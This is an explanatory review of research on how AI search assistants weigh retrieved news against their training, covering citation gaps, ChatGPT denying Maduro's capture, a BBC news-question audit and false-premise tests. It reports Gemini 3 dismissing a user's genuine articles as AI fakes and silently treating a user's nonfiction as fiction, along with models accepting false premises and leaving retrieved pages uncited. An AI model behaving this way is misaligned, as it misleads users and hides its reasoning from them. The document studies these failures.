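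Changing the passage also makes it conflict with the model's memory, but post-rationalization is hardest to detect when the two agree. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without passages for 220 claims, and it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. This shows that the model usually follows the passages when they conflict with its memory. Abbas and colleagues regard whether it uses passages that agree with its memory as an open problem, which this test doesn't resolve.

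### Pages read but not cited

A model can also retrieve pages without citing them. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) defines the attribution gap as the number of relevant pages in a model's search log minus the number it cites. The study used about 14,000 answers that 11 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google gave to real users in March and April 2025.

For a typical question about current affairs with five search results, Perplexity's Sonar models and Google's Gemini models each left about three relevant pages uncited. Gemini gave no citations in 92% of its answers, although in 34% its log also listed no visited pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o models left only about 0.2 relevant pages uncited, but OpenAI seems to have omitted many uncited pages from the logs. One sign of this is that 7% of the GPT-4o models' citations pointed to pages that weren't in the logs, though some of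 those addresses may have come from training.

The study treats every logged page as relevant, but a model may leave a page uncited because it repeated another page or didn't help. The attribution gap therefore measures how many retrieved pages go uncredited, some of which may not have affected the answer. Finding out which pages affected the answer would take removal tests, which an outside researcher can't run on a commercial assistant without controlling which pages reach the model.

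## Deployed assistants answering news questions

Someone using ChatGPT or Gemini can't control which pages reach the model, but asking about recent news can partly make up for this. If an event happened after the model's training cutoff, the weights can't contain it, so an answer without retrieval should be out of date. A current answer must then have come from retrieval, unless the model guessed.

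Models can sometimes guess facts that changed after their cutoffs. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected facts of this kind for the models they tested, including footballers' clubs and companies' quarterly revenue. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the current value for 24 of the 103 open questions it answered (23.3%).

An outdated answer is harder to interpret because the assistant may not have searched, or may have found only old pages. It discounted the evidence only if it retrieved the news and still gave its old answer.

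### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

Early on January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Associated Press reported the capture by 8:35 a.m. Eastern time (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026). Hours after the raid, Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Claude and Google's assistant didn't make this mistake, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

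CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes a retest of a prompt that Wired gave ChatGPT on January 3. The version Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center gave it the same prompt on January 5. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concludes that ChatGPT had failed to search on January 3. Assistants don't search for every question because searching takes time and computing power, and their makers don't disclose what triggers a search.

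If the Tow Center is right, ChatGPT had no snippet to discount, so its denial was an ungrounded answer. The only evidence in the prompt was the user's question, which was weak evidence for a surprising claim because people also ask about rumours. Some doubt was therefore reasonable, but a model whose training data ended more than a year earlier had no grounds for a flat denial.

The correct answer in the January 5 retest doesn't show why ChatGPT's behaviour changed, because it fits both proposed explanations. Marcus, who got a correct answer within a couple of hours, suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem, while the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Asking the question 20 times on the first morning would have helped to distinguish the two, because a mixture of denials and correct answers would point to inconsistency.

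Perplexity may have failed in a different way. Its reply said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", a date that could have come from pages published before the raid. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to the Tow Center, this led the system to use less computing power on the answer.

### Gemini 3 and the date

A conversation with Gemini 3 in November 2025 shows actual discounting. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its November 18 release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024.

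*Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes Karpathy's account of Gemini denying that the year was 2025. Karpathy showed it articles, images and Google Image Search results from that year. Gemini answered that they were fakes he had made with generative AI, and pointed to supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then noticed that Gemini's search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini searched the web and accepted the date.

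Bayes' rule may explain why more articles didn't help. If a model treats the user's evidence as probably invented, a tenth article is no more surprising than the first, so it adds almost nothing. That assumption is less plausible for the search tool's results, because the user doesn't supply them. Kawada and Kellis's models likewise gave up their priors more readily when tools contradicted them than when users did. Gemini's prior was also poor, because it didn't account for the months between a model's training cutoff and its release.

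This is one anecdote, and Karpathy suspected the test version had "a stale system prompt", meaning outdated background instructions. Mowshowitz collects a few similar reports. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini to edit her nonfiction. A summary of the model's reasoning showed it was treating her text as fiction set in the future, but nothing in its reply indicated this. Another user said Gemini often doubted the date during coding sessions and sometimes doubted web search results too, so a search tool evidently doesn't always solve the problem. People tend to post their strangest conversations, so these reports can't show how common the behaviour is.

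### 2,100 questions from the BBC

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day the researchers took new articles from six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). They used Gemini 3 Flash to turn the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each about a detail such as a figure, name or quotation. The models answered with their makers' own search tools switched on. The researchers ran the tests through the interfaces for software developers (APIs), so the consumer apps might behave differently.

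The table also includes results from a smaller test with false premises:

| Model | All questions right | Hindi questions right | False-premise questions right | False premises flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
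| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | – | – |

Removing the answer options lowered accuracy from 86.9% to about 71% when the researchers asked the same questions both ways on one day in April. The ranking of the models didn't change.

Every model did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but GPT-5 answered 10%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) traces that figure to an English-language industry site, to which GPT-5 apparently deferred.

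Language may not account for the whole gap. BBC Hindi published more local stories, and the models did worse on those in every language. All the queries also came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages.

Accuracy on the US and Canada questions fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%, when search was switched off. Random guessing would give 20%, so the models could often work out the answer from older knowledge and the options. A right answer on this test is therefore weaker evidence of retrieval than a right answer to an open question. The drop is also a net figure, so it doesn't show whether the models got some questions right without search but wrong with it.

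### Errors in retrieval, reading and weighing

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 38.8% to a failure to find relevant material, 32.7% to a relevant page that gave different details, and only 3.3% to misreading the correct source. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

The category closest to discounting is "inference override", in which a model puts its own reasoning or beliefs ahead of what it retrieved. It accounts for 123 errors, which is 8.2% of the errors and about 1% of all 12,600 answers. Because the audit didn't count conflicts, these figures don't show how often models discount conflicting snippets.

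Gemini 3 Pro overrode its sources in 21.2% of its errors, compared with 5.8% to 9.7% for the other models, but these percentages don't show that it did so more often. Gemini made only about 132 errors, so its share amounts to about 28 cases. GPT-4o mini made about 651 errors, so even the lowest share, 5.8%, would give it about 38 cases.

Failures of retrieval can also be hard to separate from failures of weighing. One question asked for the budget per episode of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry*. The BBC article put it at less than C$5 million, or US$3.6 million. Claude found one page with the Canadian figure and another with "about $3.6 million", and it chose C$3.6 million because that figure seemed more specific. Claude had found the right figure and then given another snippet more weight, but the researchers present the error as a failure of retrieval and grounding.

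Some answers were scored as errors only because they disagreed with the BBC. A BBC article said that *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the season averages on Wikipedia, chose five million, and was marked wrong.

The three judges all agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors, so the shares are approximate. Suzgun and colleagues also point out that the model helps write the queries and choose the sources. A "retrieval failure" may therefore begin with the model's prior belief, as in Xiao and Yu's experiments, where a wrong hypothesis steered the search.

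### Questions with a false premise

For the false-premise test, the researchers changed one detail in each of 100 English questions and added a sixth option, declining to answer, which was the correct answer. GPT-5 scored 19%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions over the same days, the four models tested scored between 88% and 96%.

One altered question, about Jesse Jackson Jr.'s birth name, included the claim that he had died at 84. His father, the civil rights leader, was the one who had died. GPT-5 answered "Jesse Louis Jackson Jr.", the name its cited pages give for the living son, and did not correct the false claim that he had died.

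Grok 4 scored highest, although it flagged fewer false premises than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude. Suzgun and colleagues credit its search results, which they say often led it to the facts. Grok may also have been more likely to choose the option for declining, which would raise its score even when it hadn't detected anything wrong.

Accepting a false premise differs from deferring to a snippet because the premise comes from the user. The model may have written queries that assumed the premise and so never found the pages that contradict it, or it may have read those pages and disregarded them. The researchers think models look for information that fits the user's account, but the scores alone can't show which failure occurred.

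### Kremlin-linked claims

An assistant can also repeat a falsehood because few reliable pages cover the subject. In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for including in its count answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

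On April 22, 2025, researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through the products' ordinary websites. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 416 answers in all. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad ones, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the links result from "data voids", subjects that reliable sources barely cover, and not from a successful campaign to manipulate the models.

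This explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers had Pravda links. Gemini, which never linked to Pravda, gave 14 of the other 17. Those answers could have come from other poor sources, from training or from plain error. Gemini's repeated answers also disagreed with each other about 17% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots.

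The 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting its claim are also ambiguous. The chatbot may have discounted the Pravda page, or it may have relied on a better page in the same results. The audit didn't test the chatbots without search, so it can't show what each would have answered without it.

### Switching search on and off in a product

Adding a run without search would still leave several causes of an outdated answer mixed together. Switching search on usually allows a model to search but doesn't require it to. Walters and colleagues cite a study by Kale (2026) in which four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that required it. On the remaining questions the models had no snippets to weigh, so an outdated answer would not be evidence of how they weigh them.

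Products also differ in which pages they use. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers in the February audit, while Claude never did. Suzgun and colleagues think this is partly because some companies respect the BBC's restrictions on automated access and others don't. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) isolates the effect of the search provider by giving the same agent results from different commercial search services.

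The assistants also differ in their hidden instructions. Grok's published prompt describes its knowledge as "continuously updated", with no strict cutoff. The published prompt for Claude's consumer app includes a cutoff date and an instruction to warn users about later developments. OpenAI and Google don't publish theirs. Suzgun and colleagues say the public evidence isn't enough to establish how much these instructions contributed to the differences in their results.

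A reply alone can therefore suggest the wrong cause of an error. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The log shows that Luna ran a single query, which included Chriss's name and searched only PayPal's own site. Luna received 18 results, opened none of them and cited an old article. Unless another result named Lores, Luna had no contrary evidence to discount, though the reply alone might suggest that it had kept to its training despite the search.

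### Replaying the logged snippets

A better test would feed the product's own snippets back to the same model. The experimenter asks the question through the developer interface with search on, and saves the queries, the retrieved snippets and the answer. The same model then answers with search off, once with the saved snippets in the prompt and once without them. These two search-off runs form a paired probe, which needs the same repeats and placebo text as any other paired probe.

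If ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture had come with a full log, the results would have pointed to different causes:

| What the log shows | Answer when the snippets are replayed | Likely cause of the denial |
|---|---|---|
| No search | No snippets to replay | The decision to search |
| Only pages from before the raid | Denies the capture | The pages returned |
| Reports of the capture | Denies the capture | Too little weight on the snippets |
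| Reports of the capture | Reports the capture | Hidden instructions, another part of the product, or chance |

Giving one company's snippets to another company's model would further separate the effect of the retrieved pages from the effect of how the model weighs them. But the method needs complete logs, which Jack and colleagues, for example, didn't have. The experimenter also can't copy a consumer app's hidden prompt. The replay should be run before the company updates the model.

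Walters and colleagues came close to this design. They tested Luna with OpenAI's live search and then with a fixed set of ten results per fact, built with Brave Search. Luna's accuracy on plain questions was similar, at 93.5% with live search and 91.8% with the fixed results. But it answered without opening a page in 53.6% of live runs and only 9.9% of runs with the fixed results. How much a model reads evidently depends on the search system it uses. The fixed results weren't the ones Luna had found and came through a different search tool, so the comparison changed both the pages and the tool.

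Another of their experiments separates finding a page from accepting it. Three open models judged 50 claims that an athlete still played for a former club. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted the claim, leaving out empty replies:

| Model | No evidence | Athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt | Page available through search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
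| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 | 11 of 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 | 16 of 49 |

Gemma never accepted the outdated claim when the page was in the prompt. In all 14 of its failures with search, it had not opened any pages and relied on the short extracts in the search results, which often named both the old club and the new one.

Qwen accepted the claim naming the athlete's old club eight times with the page, but only once with no evidence. A test with the page alone would have suggested that the eight errors came from Qwen's training, but the run without evidence makes that unlikely. Qwen may have declined to judge when it had no evidence, then picked up the old club from the page's account of the athlete's career.
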